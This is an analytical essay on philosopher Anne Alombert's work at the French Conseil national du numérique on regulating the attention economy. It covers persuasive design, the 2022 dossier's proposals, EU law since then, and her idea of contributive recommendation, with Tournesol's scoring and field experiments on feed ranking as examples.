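# Anne Alombert and the Conseil national du numérique on regulating the attention economy

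## Alombert, the council and the attention economy

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher of technology who sat from 2021 to 2025 on the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), an independent council that advised the French government on digital questions. Much of her work there dealt with the attention economy, the business models that earn money by capturing and holding people's attention. She holds that the state should change how large platforms work before it restricts how citizens use them.

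Alombert lectures in contemporary French philosophy at Université Paris 8. According to the CV published by the university, she also sits on the scientific and foresight committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. She trained at the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon and wrote her thesis on Gilbert Simondon and Jacques Derrida, two philosophers who refused to treat technology as something added to human life from outside. Between 2016 and 2020 she helped design a research programme that the philosopher Bernard Stiegler ran in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris. It used a method Stiegler called "contributive research", in which researchers, residents and firms develop a technology together. Alombert's own proposals reuse the word "contributive" and draw a good deal on Stiegler's ideas.

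### An adviser without powers

The French state set up the council in 2011 and renewed it in February 2021 with a broad brief to examine the relation between human beings and digital technology. According to a leaflet from the Conseil national du numérique (2022), the Prime Minister appointed 16 members and the presidents of the two chambers of Parliament chose four parliamentarians, all for two years. Alombert, then teaching at the Université Catholique de Lille, joined at the renewal. In the press kit of the Conseil national du numérique (2021), she hoped that digital technologies, "in spite of the risks of automation and disruption", could support new collective practices if people thought about them and steered them.

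The council could hold hearings, publish and make recommendations, but it could not make rules, give orders to platforms or impose fines. Its proposals took effect only if a government, a parliament or the European Union adopted them. Alombert was never a regulator herself, and her texts are arguments addressed to regulators.

In 2025 the council became the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum). Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible, announced the change at the VivaTech trade fair on 12 June, as the news site ActuIA reported in *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*. According to the council's page *The AI and Digital Council*, a decree of 4 September then amended the 2017 decree that governed the old council, and an order of 8 September appointed the members. Legally it is the same institution, with a new name, a wider remit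 and almost entirely new members. The CIANum directory shows 17 members under two co-chairs, Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard. Alombert is not among them. Of the members who joined or stayed on in 2021, only the senator Patrick Chaize remains. CIANum's *Note d'intention* for 2025 to 2027 still lists the attention economy among the social concerns on its programme, with the protection of children online as a particular priority.

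### Four texts and who answers for them

Alombert's work at the council has left four main texts, and she does not bear the same responsibility for each.

The council published the dossier *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !* in 2022. Alombert led it with Olga Kokshagina, a fellow council member, and the title page also credits three people for their support. The text is joint, but an interview at the front gives the two women's answers separately. When asked for a single priority, Kokshagina named both European law and the schools. Alombert called law and education essential but added that persuasive design serves particular business models, so someone has to try out other models and fund other research.

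*Civilisation numérique* followed in February 2022, according to the council's press kit *Itinéraires numériques. Le temps du débat* (2023). The council's 2022 leaflet says February 2021, which must be a slip, because the members only took office that month. Nobody signed the short book individually. It appeared under the names of the co-chairs, Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles and Gilles Babinet, with Alombert in the list of members. In *Interview Anne Alombert (CNNUM)* she described it as a synthesis of the council's work in 2021 on five subjects: knowledge, false information, democratic institutions, digital money and the attention economy. The 2022 leaflet draws 18 orientations from that work, and the six on attention are the closest thing the council has to a collective position on the subject.

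*Cultiver la richesse des réseaux*, a paper by Toledano, Alombert and Cattan (2024) on opening social networks to outside services, appeared two years later, in February 2024. It grew out of a hearing before the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the state of news and information, at which Alombert appeared with the economist Joëlle Toledano and the council's secretary general, Jean Cattan. The opening lines of the English press release, the French Digital Council's *Fostering the wealth of networks* (2024), present the council as the advocate, but the text below attributes the recommendations to Toledano and Alombert.

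Alombert alone signed the last of the four, a note on recommendation algorithms (the software that decides which content each user sees, and in what order). The council released *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, by Alombert (2024), on 28 March 2024. In its press release, the Conseil national du numérique (2024) calls the note "a publication by Anne Alombert" and presents its proposals as hers.

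### From scarce attention to attention for sale

The idea behind the phrase "attention economy" is older than the web. In 1971 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, observed that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He was thinking about organisations, where managers who receive more reports than they can read should build systems to filter them. As Alombert and Kokshagina point out, he did not consider that other people might build systems to take attention from whole populations. In 1997 Michael Goldhaber applied the term "attention economy" to the internet and predicted that attention would replace money as the thing people trade. Alombert and Kokshagina think he had this backwards, since companies have learned to turn attention into money.

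Commercial television was already giving its programmes away and selling its audience's time to advertisers. Patrick Le Lay, then head of the French channel TF1, said in 2004 that the channel sold Coca-Cola "available human brain time". On this account, the programme serves the advertiser by relaxing viewers and making them receptive to the message that follows. Stiegler argued that the medium suits this purpose so well because of how it guides attention. Readers have to turn the pages and imagine the sounds and images, whereas a film supplies them and viewers' attention follows its pace. In his view, this is why people sit through programmes that bore them and the advertisements afterwards.

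Alombert and Kokshagina list four ways in which platforms differ from earlier media. Smartphones keep the device within reach all day. Continuous feeds leave users little time to go back over what they have just seen. Companies collect data on each person and use it to make predictions and suggestions. Users also contribute to the business through the traces they leave, while television viewers only watched. Platforms can choose an advertisement for each person and count the clicks, whereas broadcasters sold a time slot and a rough type of viewer.

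Competition makes this worse, through a mechanism the dossier takes from the researchers Emmanuel Kessous, Kevin Mellet and Moustafa Zouinar. Each company has to make its signal a little stronger to be noticed, but together these stronger signals create more noise, so every company has to strengthen its signal again. No single firm can stop without losing users to the others, which is a reason to look to regulation instead of the goodwill of individual firms.

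### What each business model needs from the user

"Attention economy" covers companies that want rather different things. Alombert and Kokshagina sort them by their main source of income.

| Model | Examples | Who pays | What the company seeks from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Google, Facebook, YouTube | Advertisers | More time on the service |
| Freemium | Spotify, Deezer, Candy Crush | Advertisers and the users who choose to pay | More time on the service |
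| Subscription | Netflix, Disney+ | Subscribers | More time on the service |
| Commission or direct sale | Uber, Airbnb, Amazon, Booking | Buyers, or sellers through a cut of each sale | A purchase, however long or short the visit |

Advertising is the most common of these among platforms. A free service gathers users quickly, and each new user makes a network more useful to the rest, so early leaders tend to stay ahead. Platforms earn little from each person. In the second quarter of 2018, Facebook earned about 6 dollars per user worldwide and 8.76 dollars in Europe, or 2.92 dollars a month. A company that earns so little per user needs a huge number of users who return often. It also needs their data, because advertisers pay to reach the right people as well as to reach many.

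Freemium services offer a free version, often with advertisements, and a paid version that removes the advertisements or adds features. Free mobile games similarly offer small purchases inside the game.

The subscription row is the least convincing. A Netflix subscriber who watches forty hours a month pays the same as one who watches four. Netflix needs subscribers to watch enough to renew, which gives it a reason to start the next episode automatically, but an extra hour of viewing brings in no extra money, whereas it would if each hour carried advertisements. In her 2024 note, Alombert nonetheless treats Netflix as the heir of Le Lay's television, citing the well-worn line that its main competitor is sleep. If she is right, removing advertising would not end the contest for people's time. If the weaker incentive leads to milder design, the difference between business models matters a great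 deal to a regulator, and using a single label for all of them hides it.

Companies that depend on commissions would be happy with a very short visit as long as it ended in a sale. Few visits do, since the dossier quotes a 2020 estimate that on average only 3.5 per cent of visitors to an online shop buy anything. Amazon's one-click purchase is an attempt to shorten the path to a sale. The estimate is hard to reconcile with another passage of the dossier, which takes up the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's remark that the digital giants "sell certainty" and says companies can now be sure every advertisement will work. Visits to a shop and responses to an advertisement are different measures, but neither the estimate nor ordinary experience suggests anything like certainty. The argument only requires that advertisements be better targeted than they were on television.

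The dossier acknowledges that its central term is weak. Kessous and colleagues called "attention economy" an incantation more than a structured field of research, and they noted that people use it for two opposite projects, extracting value from attention and helping people to protect it. The dossier uses the term in the extractive sense. Karl Pineau, co-founder of the collective Designers Éthiques, would prefer to speak of persuasion, because he is concerned that a service can influence people's behaviour whether or not they are paying attention. Alombert and Kokshagina go further and suggest "economy of manipulation". That name assumes that services manipulate people, which a regulator would still have to show case by case.

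### Attention as focus, care and memory

Alombert's own argument starts from two meanings of the French phrase *faire attention*. It can mean being *attentif*, or attentive, as when someone concentrates on a book; the opposite is distraction. It can also mean being *attentionné*, or considerate, as when someone looks after another person; the opposite is negligence or selfishness. In the dossier's opening interview, Alombert says that the first is a psychic capacity and the second a social one, and that the two go together. One might leave people to remedy their own loss of concentration, but the case for public action is much stronger if a feed also weakens the care that parents, pupils, colleagues and citizens take of one another, because the damage then reaches people who may never have opened the application.

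A pair of French adjectives cannot establish that. The dossier notes that English divides these meanings among several words, including *care*, *heed* and *attentiveness*. Some link is plausible, since nobody can look after a child without noticing the child. But showing that hours of scrolling make people less considerate would require separate evidence from any about concentration.

Stiegler gave the idea more structure by defining attention as "a combination of retentions and protentions", terms he took from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A retention is something the mind holds on to. Primary retention is part of perception. To hear a melody, a listener must still hold the note that has just sounded. Secondary retention is memory, such as recalling the melody the next day. Memories shape new perceptions, so two people at the same concert do not hear quite the same thing. They also produce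 protentions, which are expectations of what comes next. Because people have different pasts, they attend to the world differently, and Stiegler regarded this variety as a form of wealth for a society.

To these he added tertiary retention, memory that people keep outside themselves in a diary, a letter, a photograph or a database. His account therefore treats technology as part of how the mind works. Outside records support memory and attention, but they can also short-circuit them. Alombert and Kokshagina give the example of autocomplete on a phone. If the software shows me how to spell a word, I no longer have to remember spelling rules or pay attention to the language I am using.

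Delegation alone cannot be the harm in this example. Writing down an appointment also hands over memory, as the dossier acknowledges, and few people think that diaries have harmed them. Someone who stops worrying about spelling may have more attention left for what the sentence means. There has to be some way to tell a record that helps people think from one that replaces their thinking. Stiegler's terms describe this difference but give no way to measure it.

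Stiegler's older complaint about television also needs adjusting for personalised feeds. He feared that a mass audience watching one programme would come to share the same memories and expectations, and so lose its variety. A personalised feed shows each user something different, but Alombert argues in her 2024 note that it still strengthens the habit of following the crowd, because recommendation algorithms promote whatever has already drawn the most reactions.

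## The 2022 dossier: regulating design before restricting users

*Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !* synthesizes academic papers, books, press articles, a few documentaries and interviews with thirteen people. Alombert and Kokshagina conducted the interviews but ran no experiment or survey of their own. The interviewees included the literary scholar Yves Citton, the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, the designer Karl Pineau and the law professor Célia Zolynski. Tisseron and another interviewee, Éric Salobir, also sat on the council. None of the thirteen was an economist or worked for a large platform, which is a little odd for a text about an economy that large platforms run.

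The council published the dossier in January 2022 (the press release is dated 13 January 2021, evidently by mistake). Three public discussions followed, on law in February, education in March, and technology and business models in April. They came too late to shape the proposals, but the later book edition reports what people said.

### How a design holds attention

Persuasive technology is digital design meant to influence what people do. Its study, captology, developed around the researcher B. J. Fogg at Stanford, in a laboratory where many designers of digital services trained. They usually aim for engagement, meaning the clicks, shares and viewing time that a company can count.

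Alombert and Kokshagina take their basic model from Nir Eyal's design manual *Hooked*, which describes a cycle of four steps. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts an action, such as opening the application. The user finds a reward, perhaps a friend's approval, and then invests something in the service, such as a post, a contact or some money. That investment gives the user more to lose by leaving and gives the company material for the next trigger. After enough rounds, people open the application unprompted. The psychologist Larry Rosen estimates that people check Facebook every 15 minutes on average, half the time without receiving a notification.

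Notifications exploit a reflex to respond to any signal of change. Some tell users that a friend has tagged them in a photograph but make them open the application to see it. Inside the application, good posts appear unpredictably among dull ones, like wins on a slot machine, so the next swipe might always bring a good one. Endless feeds and autoplay remove the moment at which a person would otherwise stop and decide whether to go on. Snapchat also uses the fear of loss. A flame appears once two people have exchanged messages on three consecutive days, and an hourglass warns them when it is about to disappear.

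Deceptive interfaces, or dark patterns, steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a cookie banner with no button for refusing. Companies refine many of these features through A/B testing, in which they show two versions to different users and keep the one that performs better.

The dossier's general claim is that such techniques work below the level of awareness and set off a reflex before the person can reflect. This fits some techniques better than others. Few people notice that a feed has no end, but Snapchat users can see the hourglass and may resent it while obeying it. The biological evidence is also weaker than it looks. Alombert and Kokshagina rely on a web series by the broadcaster Arte for the claim that each "like" releases dopamine, and on a CBS News report for the claim that an unchecked phone raises the stress hormone cortisol. They concede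 that people once sat beside the landline all afternoon for fear of missing a call. Some of the compulsion comes from caring about other people, and they object to companies feeding it for profit.

### What the evidence of harm can carry

Alombert and Kokshagina sort the harms under three headings from the philosopher Félix Guattari: mental, social and environmental ecology. They warn that research on health is unsettled and that cause and correlation are hard to separate, though they give this warning too little weight in some passages.

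On concentration, the dossier cites Yeykelis and colleagues, who found in 2014 that people at a screen shifted their attention every 19 seconds on average. Other studies link heavy multitasking to distractibility and to less grey matter in brain regions that help people hold on to a goal. But people who are already easily distracted may multitask more, and a difference between two groups' brain scans cannot show whether the multitasking or the brain difference came first. In 2014, Ralph and colleagues found no notable harm to attention, and Lui and colleagues found in 2012 that multitaskers did better on some other mental tasks.

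The findings on memory are just as mixed. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that people who expect to look something up remember the information itself less well but remember better where to find it. Storm and Stone found in 2015 that saving information on a device can free people to remember other things. Their finding supports the doubt about Stiegler's autocomplete example, because it shows that relying on a device to remember something is sometimes helpful.

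The dossier reports that social media use is associated with anxiety, depression and poor sleep, especially among teenagers who spend more than two hours a day on it. Passive browsing seems worse than using social media to talk to people. There is no recognised addiction to screens or smartphones as such; the World Health Organization recognises only video gaming disorder.

American surveys put daily screen time at 2 hours 45 minutes between the ages of two and four, and at 6 hours 40 minutes of leisure use between 13 and 18. Poorer children get the most exposure. Yet the separate effect of screens on development shrinks once researchers account for a lack of toys, leisure activities and adults with time to play. Heavy screen use may be partly a symptom of other problems at home, such as cramped housing and exhausted parents.

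The social evidence is also mixed. Godefroy Dang Nguyen and Virginie Lethiais studied 2,000 French Facebook users and found that the network did not replace close relationships. People with the richest social lives offline were also the most active on it. Other work links social media use to isolation. On the environment, the dossier argues that screens distract people from their surroundings, advertising encourages consumption, and data centres use energy. It provides no measurements to support these arguments and does not estimate how much of that energy use comes from capturing attention.

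Most of these studies measure time, multitasking or social media use in general, whereas the dossier proposes regulating design. A rule against autoplay would be easier to justify with evidence of how removing autoplay alone affects people. Platforms can make this comparison with A/B tests, but they run them mainly to see which version performs best commercially. Independent access to such tests would help the argument for regulating design more than another survey of screen time.

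### Twelve proposals, half of them legal

In their press release, Alombert and Kokshagina put forward twelve "levers" for debate. The dossier phrases the six legal levers as questions, and some of these are much more developed than others.

The first is a right to know how a service captures attention. The idea comes from Zolynski and two co-authors, who modelled it on data protection law. Companies would have to explain their techniques and purposes clearly, and capture no more attention than the service needs. They might also display the engagement score they assign to each piece of content. An "attention protection officer" inside the company would check compliance. The limit on capture is the stronger part of the proposal, because a notice will do little if persuasion really works below awareness, and people tend to dismiss notices anyway, as they do with cookie banners.

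The second lever, a European policy on the business models themselves, is the most ambitious. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online services, was still under negotiation, and Alombert and Kokshagina saw three weaknesses in the Commission's draft. It seemed to treat manipulation as something users do to a platform. It left platforms to identify their own risks, and might never treat the core of a business model as a risk needing correction. It also left supervision largely to the country where a company has its headquarters, and they had little confidence in Ireland because of its record on data protection. They thought it "very probable" that the DSA would miss the problem. Their alternative would also cover video-on-demand and dating services. Public authorities would identify harmful practices in continuous discussion with companies, researchers and civil society,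 then oversee the remedies.

The third proposal is a right to configure what one sees. Following the French national human rights commission, the dossier suggests that users should choose the kinds of content they receive, whose posts appear and how the service presents them, and should have an option without personalised recommendation. They would have both a quick setting and a detailed one. The default matters a lot because many people never open the settings. Elsewhere in the dossier, Alombert and Kokshagina suggest that notifications should be off by default, which is a smaller change but might well have more effect.

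The fourth proposal would penalise abusive and deceptive design. Salobir compares such design to subliminal images, which French broadcasting rules forbid in advertising because viewers cannot defend themselves against them. Pineau asks where a ban would stop. His association, Designers Éthiques, has tried to grade persuasive features from A to G by how far they infringe a user's freedom, and he describes the grading as the hardest part. Alombert and Kokshagina accept his point and want common indicators of harm before any penalties. That is sensible, but it means that in 2022 they still needed research before they could propose an enforceable rule.

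The fifth would strengthen the right to disconnect, which a French law of 2016 gave to employees. The writer Evgeny Morozov objects that people may merely swap work email for Facebook. The dossier quotes him without answering his objection or saying what a stronger right would contain. The sixth is interoperability, which would let people leave a network without losing their contacts on it.

Five more levers concern education and social policy. Public campaigns would explain the risks, including to parents absorbed in their own phones. Schools would teach how digital media work and help design tools that support sustained and shared attention. Researchers from several disciplines would study "technologies of the mind" and help train teachers and health workers. At a secondary school in Saint-Paul-de-Fenouillet, in the Pyrenees, teachers had already organised six months of seminars for themselves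 on attention. The fifth of these levers concerns places to meet, because teenagers with nowhere to go tend to meet online.

The twelfth calls for public support for alternative digital tools, such as software that lets a group annotate a text or film together. It is the closest to Alombert's own priority. At the February discussion she argued that a cultural policy for attention must also be a policy for the cultural industries, so that someone builds the alternatives. In the press release, Kokshagina emphasized design that serves attention instead of turning it into money. The two positions are compatible, but Kokshagina's would be easier for a regulator to carry out.

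### Platforms first, citizens second

In that press release, Alombert said she wanted to fight the dangers of these models without condemning screens in general or imposing restrictions that destroy freedom. The dossier argues that the harm comes from particular designs that serve particular business models, so limiting users leaves its source untouched. It also argues that individual discipline is useful but cannot be enough against techniques that people do not notice. And someone who gives up social media still lives in a country where it affects elections, as the former Google designer Tristan Harris points out.

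She gives China as an example of what to avoid. In August 2021, it barred minors from online games on weekdays and allowed them three hours at weekends. Tisseron infers a political motive because players talk to each other and the rule didn't cover social networks or offline games, but Alombert and Kokshagina offer no further evidence for this. The objection to the rule, whatever its motive, is that the state decides how every family's children spend their evenings while the games stay the same.

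Age limits are a harder case. The philosopher Gaspard Koenig proposed closing social networks to under-16s, as France already forbids the sale of alcohol to minors. His best argument is that leaving the matter to families widens inequality, because educated parents find ways to restrict their children's use, while poorer children are more often alone with a screen. A common rule would also avoid the risk that a parent who acts alone cuts a child off from friends. The dossier's own premises support him too. If adults cannot defend themselves against persuasive design, twelve-year-olds certainly cannot, and many will have grown up by the time regulators develop indicators.

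Tisseron replies that social networks already exclude under-13s and that many children join at nine, so the first job is to enforce the existing limit. This is a good objection to passing another unenforced rule, but a weaker one to age limits themselves, since an effective limit would also bind the platform, which would have to turn away users it wants. One drawback is that adults might have to prove their age. Alombert's case for regulating design before restricting users is persuasive for adults. For children, both can be done at the same time, as the dossier partly acknowledges when it calls limits on children's screen use essential.

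### The government's reply and the law since

The dossier reached the National Assembly within weeks. On 25 January 2022, Bernard Perrut, a deputy for the centre-right party Les Républicains, submitted a written question, *Limitation des effets néfastes de la course à la captation de l'attention*, asking how the government would limit the harm caused by the race to capture attention. He did not name the dossier, but parts of his question repeat its summary almost word for word.

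The government answered on 3 May. It acknowledged the council's report and pointed to an information site for parents, a law of 2 March 2022 on parental controls, and the DSA, but did not credit the dossier for any of them. The first two rely on families to manage the problem, which is roughly the reverse of Alombert's order of priorities. In its reply to Perrut, the government also contradicted her forecast about the DSA, saying that platforms would have to remedy systemic risks, including harm to mental capacities or health.

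The final DSA, adopted in October 2022, supports much of that answer. Very large platforms must assess risks to mental wellbeing, including those from their recommendation systems, and the preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction. The regulation bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. The Commission itself supervises how the largest platforms carry out their risk duties, which addresses the concern about Ireland. However, platforms still assess their own risks first, and subscription video services such as Netflix are not subject to these duties.

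In December 2023 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on addictive design, which called for new rules against the most harmful practices and for a "right not to be disturbed", with attention-seeking features off by default. This resembles the dossier's suggestion about notifications, but designers had been making the same case for years, so the similarity doesn't show that the dossier influenced the resolution.

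The Commission has since applied the DSA to TikTok. In August 2024 the company made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the regulation. These features largely match the dossier's list of techniques, and the Commission treated them as TikTok's own choices. The planned Digital Fairness Act would address addictive design through consumer law, which could cover services too small for the DSA's strictest duties.

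France has meanwhile pursued age limits. A law of July 2023 required parental consent for children under 15 to have social media accounts, but it did not take effect because it depended on the European Commission confirming that it complied with EU law. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted to ban social media for children under 15.

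## Ranking content by people's judgements instead of engagement

Even with autoplay removed or notifications switched off, a platform could still choose the order of posts. Alombert's March 2024 note is about that order. She argues that anyone can post on a social network, but the few companies that own the networks decide which posts other people see, and neither users nor their elected representatives can inspect the criteria. People once moved around the web by following links they had chosen, but recommendation software now steers them.

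Figeac (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied YouTube's News section during the 2022 French presidential campaign and found that users' accumulated preferences did not fully explain what the section showed. A structural bias in the recommendation system also helped to keep far-left and far-right politicians prominent. This weakens a defence that a platform could make, that its software only gives people more of what they like. It also supports Alombert's view of who holds the power, though it doesn't show that YouTube intended the result.

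She also objects to engagement as a measure because it counts angry reactions the same as admiring ones, which helps shocking or violent posts do well, and because bots can produce the clicks. Her French example, reported by *Libération*, is the thousands of fake Twitter accounts that Éric Zemmour's team created during the same 2022 campaign. Some of her other evidence is weaker. She cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for the claim that automatic recommendation lets ten publishers spread 69 per cent of climate-sceptic content on social networks. But ten publishers could reach that share without automatic recommendation, by producing most of the material or having the most followers.

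Alombert wants citizens to influence what the platforms' software promotes. Better moderation would not be enough for her, because platforms would still do most of it and their profits often do not depend on whether information is good. If a government took over moderation, citizens would have no more say than before. Letting citizens influence promotion also avoids censorship, although a post at the bottom of every feed reaches hardly more people than a deleted one.

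### From clicks to judgements

Alombert proposes an alternative she calls "contributive recommendation". People evaluate what they have watched or read against criteria that their group shares, and software ranks content by those evaluations. Universities, newspapers, associations, political parties or groups of film lovers could each run such a system. She suggests that a jazz lover would probably get more from musicians' evaluations than from YouTube's algorithm. A little-watched video could rise if its raters thought it important, and its maker would have less reason to copy formats that attract clicks. She thinks following the right accounts is no substitute, because platforms bury those accounts' posts among many others.

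Alombert compares choosing a recommendation system to choosing a newspaper. Readers of the conservative *Le Figaro* or the communist *L'Humanité* know roughly what selection to expect and read each article with that in mind. On YouTube or TikTok, users do not know who selected a video for them or why. She also draws a comparison with public broadcasting, which keeps some radio and television from depending entirely on ratings and advertising. She wants the state to fund research and help many citizen-run systems emerge, but not to own a social network.

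The comparison with public broadcasting makes Alombert's proposal look a little stronger than it is. Public broadcasters have budgets and legal duties, and they reach people who weren't looking for them, while a contributive system starts with none of these.

An invented example shows how the ranking would change. Suppose a platform has two videos and raters score each from 0 to 10.

| Invented example | Video A | Video B |
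|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reliability | 3 | 9 |
| Importance | 4 | 8 |
| Average of the two judgements | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Ranking by viewing time puts A first, while ranking by the two judgements, weighted equally, puts B first by 8.5 to 3.5. The weights are an editorial choice, and a group that cared about entertainment would use other criteria and might prefer A.

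People can fake judgements, just as they can fake clicks. Suppose 10 real people give an article a 3 for reliability and 20 fake accounts give it a 10. The average rises to 7.7. If the system counts each unverified account as one tenth of a person, the average falls back to 4.2. But an attacker with 200 fake accounts can raise it to 7.7 again, so the system also has to limit the combined influence of all unverified accounts.

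### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

Alombert's main evidence that contributive recommendation can work is Tournesol, a platform run by an association of the same name, on which volunteers compare YouTube videos. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explained that contributors choose two videos and move a slider towards the one they think better, leaving it in the middle if they see no difference. Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings because people overuse the ends of a rating scale and mean different things by the same number. For example, a mathematics video with very strict viewers might score lower for reliability than a sloppy video with easygoing ones.

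Contributors to Tournesol can compare videos on ten criteria, including reliability, importance and clarity. Only one criterion, whether a video "should be largely recommended", appears by default, because the founders did not want to overwhelm newcomers. They also expected most people to interpret the other criteria from their names, without reading the definitions. Much of the data is therefore probably overall verdicts, which are less detailed than Alombert's description of shared criteria suggests.

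*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring method that Tournesol has used since September 2023. The settings and totals below come from the paper's September 2024 revision. The software first computes separate scores for each contributor, choosing those whose differences best explain where that person put the slider, which now runs from −10 to 10. If *g* is the difference between two videos' scores, the expected slider position, as a fraction of its maximum, is coth(*g*) − 1/*g*. A difference of 1 corresponds to a slider position of about 3, and a difference of 3 to about 6.7. The software can therefore score videos A, B and C for someone who has compared only A with B and B with C.

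These personal scores are not yet comparable, because one contributor may have judged only excellent videos and another only poor ones. The software uses the 100 most active contributors who are sufficiently trusted as a reference, and adjusts everyone else's scale to theirs using videos that both have judged.

Users get full trust if their email address is at a domain where it is hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's, and none if it is from a free email service. Trusted users can also vouch for others, but each vouch passes on only a fraction of their trust. If a newcomer's only backer is a fully trusted user who has vouched for nobody else, the newcomer gets a trust score of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

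The system still gives a small vote to accounts without enough trust. On any one video, these extra votes can total at most two plus a tenth of the trusted total. In the invented example, if the 10 real raters were all fully trusted, the fake accounts would share three votes whether there were 20 of them or 20,000, and a simple average would stay at 4.6.

Tournesol is designed to give each video a score that about a fifth of the weighted judgements fall below, rather than a simple average. A video that nearly everyone finds good therefore ranks above one that half the contributors love and half detest. This rewards consensus, but it also makes it easier to push a video down the ranking than up, because a hostile minority needs only about a fifth of the votes.

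The protection is also weaker for videos with few raters. If only one trusted person has judged a video, untrusted accounts can outvote that person by about two to one. The damage is limited because, at the final stage, one full vote can move a video that starts at zero by at most about 10 points on a public scale from −100 to 100. Untrusted accounts with a combined weight of two votes could therefore move it by about 20 points.

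### Few raters, and unusual ones

By September 2024, over 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. On average, each person made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11, but many videos appeared in far fewer. On *Tournesol (English)*, a discussion forum, an active user reported having compared about 200 videos, around half of which nobody else had compared. Mozilla's page for the Tournesol browser extension, which shows the recommendations on YouTube, listed 1,707 Firefox users in May 2026. Even allowing for other browsers, this is tiny beside YouTube, where people were already watching a billion hours a day in 2019.

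Part of the difficulty is that comparing two videos takes more thought and effort than clicking "like", so fewer people do it. *The Benefits of Diversity*, by Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), some of whom belong to the Tournesol association, suggests collecting both quick ratings and comparisons. In their simulations, the combination could beat either method alone for the same total effort when the order of the best items mattered most and the system saved comparisons for those items. The simulations used artificial data, so they don't show whether busy people would supply enough of either.

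The raters are also unlikely to resemble the public. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that relying on trusted email domains "excludes most potential contributors". They gave the domains of a Swiss university, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders as examples. Vouching and the small vote for untrusted accounts let more people take part, but people who volunteer to compare educational videos are still an unusual group.

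A small and highly educated group of raters is a real problem if recommendations are supposed to follow "the opinion of citizens", as Alombert says, or to rank what everyone should see, as Tournesol does. It matters less if the raters are like a newspaper's editors, another of her comparisons. Readers don't expect the editors of *L'Humanité* to represent France, and a few dozen jazz musicians could run a good jazz feed if users knew who they were. This version of her proposal is easier to defend and needs far fewer raters.

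A different weakness of that version is that people may choose feeds that confirm what they already think. Alombert replies that they could alternate between systems, as someone might read two different newspapers, but few people do. She also says that raters would have no reason to maximise engagement, since they neither own networks nor seek office, yet her list of possible operators includes political parties. A party has no advertising to sell, but it may well gain from outrage. Tournesol's preference for consensus would help, but a party would be unlikely to adopt it in its own recommendation system.

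### What happens when researchers change the feed

The large field experiments have not ranked feeds by citizens' reasoned judgements, but some of their results on other changes to feeds are relevant to Alombert's argument.

Her claim that engagement favours shocking content is well supported for toxic posts. In a 2022 experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so a company that hid toxic content could expect to lose money.

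*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a larger change, in which users received randomly drawn content instead of a personalised selection. Over a month, active users of Hindi-language content spent 35 per cent less time online, or about five minutes a day. Users shared 20 per cent fewer toxic posts, and those most interested in such posts shared 34 per cent fewer. Personalisation holds people's attention, but random selection also removes the cricket and recipes that people like, so the drop in time does not show that toxic posts had kept them online. The algorithm had also sent many toxic posts to users who had engaged with them before and few to others.

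Showing posts in chronological order is a simpler alternative to ranking them by engagement. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. A 2026 experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, and none on hostility between parties. So removing engagement from the ranking is not enough to improve what people see, which is a point in favour of Alombert's plan to replace it with people's judgements.

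Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that idea in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted each feed and reordered, replaced or added posts. Two alternatives promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The remaining two added either news from 95 credible outlets or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

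Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. That is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a similar reduction of 2.1 points after demoting hostile political posts on X for ten days. Stray and colleagues found no improvement in well-being or news knowledge, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

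Two of the five versions had a statistically significant effect on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, and the other added news. The news version, the closest in the experiment to Alombert's public broadcaster, was one of the two that users liked least. The version that sought approval from both parties, which resembles Tournesol's preference for consensus, did not produce a significant reduction on its own.

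People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X conflicts with the simplest version of her argument, that engagement ranking always maximises viewing time. A better feed may cost a company very little, or even earn it money. That would make regulation less of a threat to business, but it would leave unclear why the companies have not already made the change.

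The experiment may have underestimated the effects, because it covered only computers, whereas most people use social media on phones, and it could not show how creators would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking. Dropout may have had the opposite effect. The extension was installed by 17,095 people, but the final survey received only 3,739 answers, although the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

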